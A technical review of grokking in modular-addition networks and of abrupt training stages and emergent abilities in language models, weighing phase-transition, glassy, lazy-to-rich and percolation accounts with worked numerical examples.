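Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 is 37, because the count starts again after 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest. Every training step used all the training sums and shrank each weight slightly, a practice called weight decay. The network soon answered every training sum correctly but still failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 steps, its test accuracy rose steeply to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this delayed generalization in 2022 and called it grokking.

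We can't tell from a steep rise over time whether grokking is a phase transition. Water held slightly below 0 °C freezes gradually as crystals grow, although freezing is a first-order transition. A quantity that doubles at regular intervals can look flat for a long time and then rise steeply without any transition. The finite-size tests described earlier avoid this problem by comparing networks after training has settled, at different values of a control parameter such as the share of sums used for training.

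### The first-order theory

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel calculated what grokking would look like as a first-order phase transition in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023). They considered networks that train indefinitely with weight decay and added random noise, so that the weights settle into a fixed probability distribution, as the spins of a magnet do at a fixed temperature. The theory does not include training time, and its control parameters are the noise strength σ², the number of training examples and the network's width.

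In their first model, a network with one hidden layer learns a target function that depends on a single direction in the input. The target is mostly linear along this direction, with a smaller cubic part. The order parameter Φ is the overlap between a hidden unit's weights and that direction. With *d* inputs, the probability of an overlap is proportional to e^(−*d*·S(Φ)), so for large *d* almost all units sit where S is lowest. At first there is one lowest point, at zero overlap. The theory predicts that two more, near Φ = ±1, become equally low when

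*u* = *n*²σ_a² / (σ⁴*dN*)

reaches about 30.2, where *n* is the number of examples, *N* the width and σ_a² the scale of the output weights. Rubin and colleagues tested this by training ensembles of 200 networks at several sizes, starting from 700 hidden units, 150 inputs and 3,000 examples. The networks began to learn the cubic part at a σ² of about 0.18, and the change sharpened with size. Putting these values into the formula gives *u* ≈ 30, as predicted.

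Their second model performs modular addition on a clock with *P* hours. The symmetry of the task lets them treat each frequency, meaning each way of winding the numbers around a circle, separately. For a single frequency, S has the form

S(Φ) = Φ − *A*Φ² + *C*Φ³,

where Φ is now the strength of that frequency in a unit's weights, *A* grows as the noise falls, and *C* comes from an extra weight-decay term that they added to keep the frequencies separate. If *C* = 1, for example, the threshold is *A* = 2, where S equals Φ(1 − Φ)². It is zero at both Φ = 0 and Φ = 1, with a barrier between them. At *A* = 1.9, the valley near 1 is higher by 0.09, which for *P* = 113 makes it about 26,000 times less likely than the valley at zero, if one ignores the widths of the valleys. At *A* = 2.1, it is about 250,000 times more likely. The preferred strength therefore jumps, which makes the transition first-order.

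Accuracy need not jump with it. *A* also depends on the error that remains to be corrected, so each unit that specializes in a frequency lowers *A* and makes specialization less favourable for the others. Rubin and colleagues compare this to vapour in a closed vessel, where each droplet that forms lowers the pressure. The result is a mixed phase in which some units have specialized and others have not, and their proportions shift as the noise falls. For *P* = 401, the solution has a mixed phase from σ² ≈ 0.227 down to 0.175, and the error falls by about 30% over that range.

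Rubin and colleagues trained networks on the cubic target, but for modular addition they only solved the theory's equations numerically. The modular model also trains on every possible sum, which leaves no unseen sums to test for delayed generalization. More generally, the calculation replaces sums over training examples with averages over all possible inputs, and they acknowledge that this removes the gap between training and test performance. The theory therefore describes how useful features can appear discontinuously, but it does not cover the long delay that makes grokking remarkable.

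### A finite-size study

Bi and colleagues looked for a transition in trained transformers. They treated the number of hours on the clock, *p*, as the system's size and the training fraction as the control parameter. They used only prime values of *p* so that all the tasks had the same algebraic structure, and they used the same network, with an internal width of 128, throughout.

Their order parameter describes the network's internal activations on sums held out from training. The activations vary along 128 independent directions, some much more than others. The order parameter is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the variance in the top five directions to the variance in the rest. It is 0 if the top five account for half of the variance, 2.2 if they account for 90%, and 4.6 if they account for 99%. Bi and colleagues preferred it to test accuracy because they wanted to measure how the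 network represents numbers, and because its definition doesn't assume any particular algorithm.

The main sweep for addition covered 13 primes from 53 to 251 and 10 training fractions from 15% to 80%, with 50 random seeds per combination, for a total of 6,500 runs. A follow-up covered six primes from 149 to 397 and 11 fractions between 36% and 46%, also with 50 seeds per combination. As *p* increased, the order parameter rose more steeply, and the rise was concentrated around similar training fractions.

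| Test | Main sweep | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Training fraction where the Binder curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
| Advantage of a power law over a smooth crossover (AIC difference) | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest Binder value, extrapolated to infinite *p* | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The crossings did not drift significantly with size within either sweep. The third row concerns the peak of the susceptibility, which is defined here as the variance of the order parameter between seeds multiplied by the number of seeds. Bi and colleagues fitted the peak heights with a power of *p*, as expected at a true transition, and with a curve that levels off, as expected at a crossover. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) scores each fit by its remaining error and its number of adjustable constants, which is two for both fits. If each prime contributes one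 peak height, the AIC differences imply that the levelling curve left 2.4 times as much squared error as the power law in the main sweep and 16 times as much in the follow-up.

Whether the transition is continuous or first-order remains unresolved. In the main sweep, the lowest Binder value was consistent with zero, which favours a continuous transition. In the follow-up, it turned negative for the two largest primes, as happens at a first-order transition, but the distribution over seeds lacked the two peaks that coexisting phases should produce. The lack of two peaks is weaker evidence against a first-order transition than it seems. If a share *q* of the runs has a large order parameter and the rest are near zero, the Binder value is 1 − 1/(3*q*), which is negative only if *q* is below one third and equals −0.67 if *q* is one fifth. One of the two checks for separate peaks required balanced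 groups, so it could miss this kind of coexistence. The other, a smoothed histogram, had only 50 runs at each setting.

The design limits what the result can establish. A strict transition exists only as *p* goes to infinity, but a network of fixed width can't represent an unlimited number of hours. Bi and colleagues expect capacity to become the bottleneck eventually, and argue that varying the width too would mean comparing different kinds of model. The comparison with a crossover is also narrow, because their levelling curve, 1 − e^(−*bp*), never grows faster than in proportion to *p*. A crossover whose peak grew faster than that at first, and levelled off only beyond *p* = 397, would also fit the power law better.

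Some networks below the apparent boundary might have generalized with more training, since every run was limited to 40,000 steps of 512 sums each. At a training fraction of 40%, that limit allows about 18,000 passes through the training data for *p* = 53 but only 325 for *p* = 397. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for the Generalization Phase Transition in Grokking*, Kataria swept 384 configurations of simpler two-layer networks and found that the time to grok is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the training fraction. If the same held here, doubling the number of steps would move a boundary set by the time limit from 0.40 to about 0.28. A real boundary in the training fraction should not move, so longer runs could distinguish the two.

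Bi and colleagues also tested subtraction and multiplication, and found crossings and growing peaks in both. Their rough estimates of the critical fraction were 0.411 for addition, 0.465 for subtraction and 0.431 for multiplication. They tried to extract critical exponents but failed. Their estimates of 1/ν ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which pair of sizes they compared, so the data are not enough to assign grokking to a universality class.

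### Rival accounts of the delay

A phase transition in the training fraction would not explain why generalization is delayed. The main proposals give different causes for the delay, so their predictions differ.

| Account | Why generalization comes late | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-driven escape | A barrier in the loss traps the network | The logarithm of the waiting time is linear in batch size divided by learning rate |
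| Glassy relaxation | Fast fitting leaves the network in a state that changes very slowly | There is no barrier, and a more exploratory optimizer removes the delay |
| Self-organized criticality | Gradients have to become coordinated across the network | The scaling of gradient avalanches changes at the transition |
| Lazy-to-feature learning | The network first fits the data with the features it started with | Smaller initial weights remove the delay |
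| Slow drift under weight decay | The network moves gradually towards solutions with smaller weights | The drift starts after a time inversely proportional to the weight decay |

Most training uses a random batch of examples at each step, which makes the gradient noisy. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (Ersoy and Wiesner, 2026) treats this noise as an effective temperature proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. The time needed to cross a barrier should then follow the same law as a thermally activated chemical reaction, growing exponentially with the inverse of the temperature. Ersoy and Wiesner placed small linear networks in a state that captured only one of two features in the data, and measured how long the networks took to find the other. Across five learning rates, averaged over 50 seeds each, the logarithm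 of the waiting time closely followed the predicted straight line (R² = 0.991).

This confirms the law for networks with 170 parameters that the experimenters had deliberately trapped. The fit varied only the learning rate, so it did not test the dependence on batch size. By the paper's loss formula, the two states have equal loss at a weight decay of about 0.29. At 0.32, the value used for the fit, the state with both features has the higher loss, so it is unclear whether the measured times describe escape to a better solution. To imitate the usual grokking curve, Ersoy and Wiesner ran another experiment with 25 training examples and a batch size of 64. Unless they sampled with replacement, every batch contained the whole training set and there was no sampling noise. Linear networks can't memorize the noisy data in that experiment, so Ersoy and Wiesner take the result as a sign that grokking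 doesn't require memorization.

Nanda and colleagues' networks are a more serious problem for noise-driven escape as a general explanation. Each training step used all the training sums, so the effective temperature was zero and the predicted waiting time infinite, yet the networks grokked consistently. Kataria's measurements also point to a weaker dependence on the learning rate than the exponential law predicts. In that sweep, the time to grok was roughly proportional to the learning rate to the power −0.50, so halving the learning rate lengthened the delay by a factor of 1.4. Under the exponential law, a barrier that lengthens the wait 20-fold at one learning rate lengthens it 400-fold at half that rate.

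Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) offer a different physical analogy in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*. A liquid that cools too quickly to crystallize becomes a glass, which then changes very slowly. They treat training loss as energy, and compare memorization to the rapid cooling and generalization to the slow relaxation that follows. They also estimate entropy, which measures how many weight settings produce a given combination of training loss and test accuracy. A first-order transition should have a barrier, meaning that few settings lie between memorization and generalization. Ersoy and Wiesner note that the entropy estimates show no such barrier. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) points out that counting accessible settings does not describe how training moves between them. Bi and colleagues regard their shared crossings as better evidence for a transition than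 for general slowness, though this depends on whether their runs had settled.

The self-organized criticality account has the least direct evidence. In *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Wang (2026) placed a network's parameters on an artificial graph and let any gradient above a threshold spill over to its neighbours, producing avalanches. The largest avalanche grew as the number of parameters to the power *D*. Across eight network sizes, from 81 to 2,001 parameters, *D* was 0.90 before the network learned its task and 1.20 afterwards, while independent random gradients gave 0.99. The threshold was always the 90th percentile, so a tenth of the parameters exceeded it at the start whatever the network's size, which by itself gives *D* = 1. Avalanches also stopped after 20 rounds, so their size can't exceed 20 times the number of parameters, and *D* can't stay above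 1 in arbitrarily large networks. The experiment shows a change in gradients during sudden learning, but it could not observe delayed generalization because the networks trained on all four possible inputs of their task, the logical function XOR. Wang refers to a companion study for a check on modular addition.

The remaining two accounts do not depend on barriers or noise. In lazy training, weights move so little that the neural tangent kernel stays almost fixed, and the network fits the data with its initial features. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, argue that grokking occurs when a network starts out lazy, its initial features suit the task poorly, and the dataset is large enough for eventual generalization but too small for training and test loss to fall together. They found that controlling the transition from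 lazy training to feature learning also controlled grokking on MNIST, in one-layer transformers and in teacher–student networks. *Position* (2025) lists several ways to remove the delay in generalization, including smaller initial weights, smaller outputs and larger targets. These interventions are stronger evidence than a fitted curve because the account predicts their effects in advance.

Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove a related result for gradient descent with very small steps and weak weight decay. The network first fits the data almost as if there were no weight decay. After a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay strength, it begins to drift towards solutions that fit equally well but have smaller weights. Halving the weight decay should therefore double the time before the drift begins, but in Kataria's sweep it multiplied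 the time to grok by 1.56. The comparison is rough because the proof concerns the limit as weight decay approaches zero, and Kataria's formula explains only 73% of the variation. Truong (2026), in *Why Grokking Takes So Long*, similarly derives the delay from the difference in weight size between competing solutions.

Generalization does not require smaller weights, however. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* introduces an optimizer called WanD, which removed the delay without constraining the weights and found solutions that generalize despite having large weights. Weight decay could still control how quickly networks generalize in ordinary training, since WanD explores the possible weights differently.

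### The circuit behind the jump

None of these accounts depends on knowing how the network adds. Nanda and colleagues worked this out by reverse engineering. The network places each number *a* on several circles by computing cos(*w*ₖ*a*) and sin(*w*ₖ*a*), where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is the number of times that the 113 hours wind around the circle. Trigonometric identities combine these values into the cosine and sine of *w*ₖ(*a* + *b*). For each possible answer *c*, the output layer then computes

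cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

which is largest when *c* is the correct sum, and adds up the results for all circles. With one circle, the best wrong answer scores 0.998 against 1 for the correct one. The network in the main experiment used *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and no other answer more than 2.6.

Nanda and colleagues checked this account by removing parts of the computation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing everything else lowered it by 70%. They then applied the same operations to checkpoints from training. The restricted loss, computed with only the five frequencies kept, measures how well the new circuit performs without the memorized answers. The excluded loss, computed on the training data with those frequencies removed, measures how much the network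 still relies on memorization.

These measures divide training into three periods. During the first 1,400 steps, the network memorized the training sums without using the five frequencies. From step 1,400 to 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, which means the circuit was forming and taking over the training sums. Test loss dropped suddenly only after this long, gradual change, between steps 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorized answers.

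A gradual internal change can produce a steep accuracy curve because accuracy depends only on whether the correct answer has the highest score. Suppose that the circuit adds a margin to the correct answer's score, while leftover memorization adds independent noise to each of the 113 scores. If the margin equals the standard deviation of the noise, the network is right about 8% of the time. If the margin is three times as large, the network is right 66% of the time, and if it is five times as large, 99%. A steady rise in the ratio of margin to noise is therefore enough to take the network from chance to near-perfect accuracy without a phase transition.

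This makes test accuracy a poor order parameter, but it does not refute Bi and colleagues' claim. Nanda and colleagues tracked training over time at one setting of the control parameter, whereas Bi and colleagues compared networks late in training at different settings. Like the ice in the freezing water, the circuit could grow gradually in every run and still be present at the end only above a sharp threshold in the training fraction.

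It is less clear that Bi and colleagues' order parameter measures the circuit. Five frequencies need ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each. If the activations varied equally along those ten and nowhere else, the top five would hold half of the variance, and the order parameter with a cutoff at five would be 0. A cutoff at ten would give a very large value. But Bi and colleagues found that a cutoff at ten separated the directions less clearly than one at five. Their networks may use fewer frequencies or weight them unequally, or the order parameter may be responding to something else.

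An order parameter based on the circuit would avoid this ambiguity, but defining one requires knowing the circuit first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints, and describes grokking as the most complete demonstration of this approach. Nanda and colleagues say they lack a general notion of criticality that could predict when the jump will come. Working backwards is less of a problem for a study of late states. One could identify the frequencies in each of Bi and colleagues' trained networks, measure the share of the output they account for, and repeat the finite-size tests with that share as the order parameter.

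Such a study could also help determine the order of the transition. Vikrant Varma and colleagues explain grokking as a competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one that needs smaller weights for the same performance. *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) treats the two as rival regions of the loss landscape. Varma and colleagues correctly predicted that a network that has generalized can return to memorizing if it continues training on too little data. Lowering the training fraction for such networks, and raising it for networks that have only memorized, would show whether both switch at the same value. A gap between the two values that persisted in long runs and as *p* grew would favour a first-order transition.

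## Abrupt stages in the training of language models

Language models also go through abrupt stages in training, and researchers traced one of the first well-documented ones to a particular circuit. Unlike the networks in the grokking experiments, which trained repeatedly on the same few thousand sums, language models usually train on each passage of text about once, so they don't go through a long period in which they have memorized a fixed training set but fail on everything else.

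### Induction heads

An attention layer consists of several heads. For each token, a head computes how much information to take from every earlier token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied pairs of heads that together continue repeated text. Suppose a story has already mentioned the name Dursley, which the model receives as the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". The first head, in an earlier layer, adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "ley" carries the information that it followed "urs". When "urs" appears again, the second head, called the induction head, finds the earlier token that followed "urs" and raises the probability of "ley". This works for any tokens, including random sequences that never occurred in training.

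Induction heads help a model use earlier text to predict the next token, an ability called in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Loss here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, measured in nats. The difference was below 0.15 nats early in training, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed there. A gain of 0.4 nats means that the correct token is typically 1.5 times as probable at the 500th position as at the 50th. The final value was about the same for models of many sizes, but single-layer models never reached it.

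Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve also had a visible bump there and flattened steadily everywhere else. After the window, models were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage where "Mrs" had so far always preceded "Dursley". An induction head would make the same mistake by predicting "Dursley" again.

Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to test whether the heads cause the improvement, since timing alone can't show this. They let each head mix the information it uses to find a token with the same information for the preceding token, in a proportion set by training. This allows a single layer to form induction heads, which normally takes two layers. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. In small models with only attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost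 all in-context learning. The researchers did not remove heads from the largest models, and sometimes had only 15 snapshots of their training. They acknowledge that models might learn at this point to combine layers in general, which would enable induction heads and other mechanisms at once. The one-layer result counts against that explanation in small models, since a single attention layer has no other to combine with.

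*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reproduced the jump in a simpler task, where the correct answer was one of two labels shown in the input. The network first guessed between the two labels, which gives a loss of 0.69 nats. Then the loss fell suddenly to nearly zero, as second-layer heads began to attend to the correct label. Cutting the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output lowered the final accuracy from 99.99% to 99.98%.

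The transformers in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* also learned simpler strategies first. They had to infer from each sequence how likely one token was to follow another. They began with uniform guesses, then used the frequencies of single tokens, and finally switched rapidly to the frequencies of pairs. The experiments suggest that the simpler single-token solution delays the better solution based on pairs.

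### Free energy and the learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, developed by the statistician Sumio Watanabe, describes such a competition between a simple solution and an accurate one. It doesn't follow a single network through training. Instead, it asks how probable each region of possible weights is after *n* examples, according to Bayes' rule. The free energy of a region is the negative logarithm of its total probability, up to a constant that is the same for all regions, so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. For large *n*, it is roughly

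*F* ≈ *nL* + λ ln *n*,

where *L* is the lowest loss in the region and λ is the learning coefficient. The first term rewards accuracy and the second penalizes complexity.

The coefficient λ measures how quickly the volume of weights with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε decreases. This volume falls roughly as ε^λ. For a loss of *w*² + *v*², λ is 1, so making ε 100 times smaller makes the volume 100 times smaller. For *w*⁴ + *v*⁴, λ is 1/2, so the volume becomes only 10 times smaller. Each quadratic direction adds 1/2 to λ, each quartic direction adds 1/4, and a weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. Multiplying *w*² by a constant changes the curvature but not λ.

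Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 10, and a more complex one has a loss of 0.08 and a coefficient of 50. Their free energies are equal when 0.02*n* = 40 ln *n*, near *n* = 19,800.

| Examples | Free energy, simple | Free energy, complex | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,092.1 | 1,260.5 | Simple, by a factor of about 10⁷³ |
| 19,600 | 2,058.8 | 2,062.2 | Simple, by a factor of 28 |
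| 20,000 | 2,099.0 | 2,095.2 | Complex, by a factor of 47 |
| 30,000 | 3,103.1 | 2,915.4 | Complex, by a factor of about 10⁸¹ |

The preference reverses within a 2% change in *n*. The formula omits smaller terms, and a difference of 10 in those terms would move the crossing by about 560 examples. If both coefficients were ten times as large, the crossing would lie near 248,000 examples and the reversal would be about one-thirteenth as wide relative to *n*. This sharpening is expected of a first-order transition, in which two separate states exchange stability.

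The number *n* counts examples, not training steps. For each *n*, the theory describes a probability distribution over all weights, whereas training follows one path through them. A network that trains on a fixed set of 10,000 examples has the same *n* throughout, so the formula favours the simple solution at every step, even though the network's behaviour could change abruptly during training. In language models, the amount of text read does grow with every step, but the weights after 20,000 examples are still not a random draw from the Bayesian distribution for those examples, because they depend on the starting point, the learning rate and the path training took.

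To test the formula directly, one could train many networks on datasets of different sizes, let each one settle, and check whether the preferred solution changes near the predicted *n*. So far the connection to ordinary training is mostly an analogy, though a 2023 study by Zhongtian Chen and colleagues gives it some support. In small autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and reconstruct it, both Bayesian inference and gradient descent switched rapidly between ways of encoding the input, and estimates of λ changed along with the encoding.

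### Stages found with the local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient is the learning coefficient for the region around one particular setting of the weights. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated it throughout training and used its plateaus to divide training into stages. They studied a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters, similar to the small models in the induction-head study. They also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters on linear regression. Given a list of example points from a noisy linear rule, it had to predict the value at a new point.

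| Model | Training steps | Change in the same stage |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Uses word positions and learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads and learns in context |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Predicts about zero, the best guess without examples |
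| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns the rule from the examples |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Becomes less accurate on unusually large inputs |

Hoogland and colleagues found no notable change in the last stage of training in either model. The heads of the induction circuit began to write to and read from shared directions in the network before the circuit affected the outputs or the attention patterns. The circuit in the grokking experiments likewise formed before test accuracy rose.

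Training with five random seeds gave the same first four stages in the language model and the same five in the regression model. The curvature of the loss, a more common measure, revealed only one of the regression model's four stage boundaries. The method needs no prior knowledge of a circuit, unlike the restricted and excluded losses that Nanda and colleagues used for modular addition. But it can only show that something has changed, so Hoogland and colleagues had to search for behavioural and structural measures that changed in each stage, and a search over many measures is likely to find some that fit. They don't claim that changes in the coefficient cause the changes in behaviour.

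The coefficient fell in the language model's third stage and fell markedly in the regression model's third and fourth stages. In the worked example it rises instead, as a simple solution gives way to a complex one. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues regard a full explanation of these stages as an open problem.

To estimate the coefficient, researchers start a random walk at the network's weights. Each step combines a gradient step towards lower loss, random noise, and a pull back towards the starting point. The estimate is the average increase in loss along the walk, multiplied by a constant. If many directions hardly affect the loss, the walk can spread out without raising the loss much, so the estimate is low.

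If the gradient term is too strong, the walk becomes unstable and the estimate diverges. If the steps are too small, the walk ends before the estimate settles. If the tether is too loose, the walk escapes to a region of lower loss, which can make the estimate negative. Settings that work at the end of training may fail earlier. More fundamentally, the theory defines the coefficient at a minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training isn't at one. The estimates were stable anyway, and nobody has explained why.

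The estimates also depend on a multiplying constant, which for the language model was 100/ln 100, or about 21.7, based on the 100 text samples in each batch instead of the full dataset. A sample size of 100 is far from the large-*n* limit in which the theory holds. The estimates are therefore useful for comparing checkpoints, but putting them into the free-energy formula would not reliably predict when the next stage begins.

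### Word formation in a small Shakespeare model

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a transition in generated text. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million parameters to predict one character at a time, using about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare and five random seeds. They counted a generated word as correct if it occurred in the training text. Around epochs 230 to 250, the average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The number of distinct incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply in the same period, but the loss curves showed nothing unusual.

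Hong and Hong's main order parameter was the index of dispersion, the variance of a count divided by its mean. They counted correct words in windows of 21 words. The index was near 1 early in training, as it is for rare independent events, and settled below 1 after the transition. The index for incorrect words moved in the opposite direction. They interpret this as a change from scattered successes to regular, structured usage.

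A simple rise in accuracy would have the same effect. If each word is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the count has a mean of 21*p* and a variance of 21*p*(1 − *p*), so the index is 1 − *p*. It falls from 0.95 to 0.10 as accuracy rises from 5% to 90%. For incorrect words the index is *p*, so it rises. The two measures aren't independent evidence, because the correct and incorrect words in a window always add up to 21.

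Hong and Hong also interpret the temporary surge of errors as a sign of a first-order transition, as if the model had to cross a barrier. But they measured the variety of incorrect words, not their frequency. A model that has been repeating fragments such as "th" will produce a greater variety of errors as soon as its output becomes less repetitive.

### A percolation model of emergence

In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) studied how the timing of a sudden improvement depends on the data, and proposed a model to explain their results. They invented a language with 900 nouns and 18,000 properties, divided equally among ten classes. A noun could take only properties from its own class, and only 15% of those pairs were allowed in the training sentences. They trained a transformer to write sentences, unscramble them, and build them from given words,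 using new sentences at every training step.

The transformer learned to write grammatically within about 100 steps. At around 1,000 steps, its ability to match subjects, verbs and objects rose from almost zero to almost perfect. The loss dropped sharply at the same time, and performance on the other two tasks improved soon afterwards. At around 10,000 steps, the network began to combine nouns with descriptive properties it had never seen them with. Its score on this task rose from a plateau of about 15%, roughly what memorized pairs could provide, to between 30 and 35%.

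The percolation model concerns this last change. It links a noun to a property whenever the two occur together. If the sentences "men walk", "men are stoic" and "lawyers walk" all appear, a chain of links connects lawyers to stoicism, even though no sentence calls lawyers stoic. With few links, the graph consists of small separate clusters, so few such inferences are possible. Above a threshold number of links, one cluster spans much of the class.

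To see where the threshold lies, suppose that a class has *E* nouns and *K* properties, and that each possible link is present with probability *p*. A noun then has about *pK* properties, each of which leads to about *pE* nouns. The cluster keeps growing if the product *p*²*EK* is greater than 1, so the threshold is

*p* = 1/√(*EK*).

With 90 nouns and 1,800 properties per class, *p* is about 0.0025, or roughly 400 of the 162,000 possible pairs. Quadrupling the properties should double the number of pairs required.

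In the experiments, more properties delayed the transition, while the curves kept nearly the same shape. The learning of grammar and of the subject–verb–object constraints was unaffected, as expected if they are separate structures. Lubana and colleagues report that their percolation model predicts the delay, but they formulated it after observing the delay, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would have been. The model's threshold is also a number of pairs, and converting it to training steps requires another constant, the number of sentences the network needs to learn a pair. The allowed pairs amount to 60 times the threshold, so seeing a pair once is probably not enough. The constant cancels out in a comparison of two languages that the network learns at the same rate per pair. But it has to be measured, like a metric factor in physics, before the model can be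 used to predict the training step at which the transition occurs.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known claims of sudden change come from comparing models of different sizes instead of following one model through training. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They conclude that we can't predict such abilities by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. In typical graphs, performance stays at the level of guessing across several model sizes, then rises steeply.

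In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the argument, exact-match scores jump while the probability of each correct token improves smoothly. An answer counts as an exact match only if all of it is right. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and a model gets each one right independently with the same probability. As this probability rises from 0.80 to 0.95, the exact-match score rises from about 1% to 36%. At 0.70 the score is 0.08%, so the model would most likely score zero on a test with 100 questions. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) adds that such a curve looks like a jump if it has only a few points.

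The same group also searched systematically for emergence in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found none on most of its metrics. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) questions the group's criterion for emergence, which required the total improvement across models to be 100 times the median difference between successive models. In the 20-token example, models with per-token accuracies of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 have a total improvement of 35 points and a median difference of 8, a ratio of only about 4. The criterion would therefore reject the curve that the argument uses to illustrate an apparent jump.

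Smooth metrics can mislead in the other direction, because a score can improve smoothly without tracking progress on the task. Lubana and colleagues give the example of adding 10 and 11. A metric that averages the errors in each digit scores the answers 22 and 11 equally, since each has one digit that is off by one, although 22 is much closer to the correct answer, 21.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) raises a similar objection to the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities that a model assigns to each option, so lower scores are better. On a four-option test with evenly distributed correct answers, a model that always puts all its confidence in option A averages 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, even though neither model picks correct answers more often than chance. Gradual improvement of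 this kind could hide the point at which models start to tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

The 2025 survey disputes that the jumps disappear. It cites modular arithmetic, a task about chemical elements, French-to-English translation and a task involving phonetic notation, where performance remained discontinuous after the change of metric. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites the study that criticized the Brier score, which concluded that abilities appear once training loss falls below a tipping point, and that continuous metrics do not remove this tipping point. That study's largest models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. With a four- or fivefold gap between neighbouring sizes, a steep but smooth rise would be hard to distinguish from a discontinuity.

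Continuous measures recorded during training provide better evidence, because they can be taken as often as needed. The loss is continuous, and it fell abruptly when induction heads formed and also during training on the invented language. For grokking, Bi and colleagues (2026) used an order parameter that is a ratio of variances, which doesn't depend on whether answers are right. These cases rule out the claim that every jump is an artefact of scoring. They don't show that the abilities on the 2022 graphs also appeared abruptly, and *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes their suddenness as contested.

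Another proposal is that many such abilities are by-products of in-context learning. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* cites a 2024 study by Lu and colleagues, which attributes them to a combination of in-context learning, memory and linguistic knowledge. Most of the original tests did include worked examples in the prompt. However, Olsson and colleagues found that in-context learning, by their measure, was about equally strong in small and large models, so it can't by itself explain why only the large ones succeed. The large models would also have to use the examples differently or know more to begin with.

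A jump can matter even if it results from the choice of metric. A program with one wrong token may not run, so exact match may be the right measure of usefulness. Researchers can use the smooth per-token curve to predict the jump if they measure the curve in smaller models and errors in different tokens remain roughly independent.

### Size tests in language models

None of these language-model cases has passed a finite-size test. The exact-match example shows why a steep curve isn't enough to establish a transition. For 20-token answers, the score rises from 10% to 90% as per-token accuracy goes from 0.891 to 0.995. For 200-token answers, it does so between 0.989 and 0.9995, a range about a tenth as wide. If answer length counts as the system's size, this artefact passes the first test of a transition because its curve steepens with size, but it fails the second because the curves for different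 lengths never cross between 0 and 1, and the midpoint keeps moving towards perfect accuracy.

Graphs of emergent abilities can't show whether the change sharpens as the system grows, because model size is already the control parameter. A test would need a second quantity to serve as the size of the system. The induction-head study covered many model sizes, with the amount of training text as the control parameter. But the change happened over roughly the same window of training in all of them, and the snapshots of the largest models were too far apart to show whether it narrowed. Hong and Hong trained models of only one size and left finite-size scaling to future work. Hoogland and colleagues compared random seeds, which tests whether the stages recur but not whether they sharpen with size.

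The invented language is the most promising candidate, because the number of nouns and properties is a natural measure of size and percolation on random graphs is a known continuous transition. Lubana and colleagues have so far used the language to test where the transition occurs. Testing whether the transition sharpens with size would require enlarging the language and the network together, repeating each setting with far more than the three seeds they used, and checking whether the curves for different sizes cross at one value of *p*√(*EK*).

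## Whether different networks learn the same features and circuits

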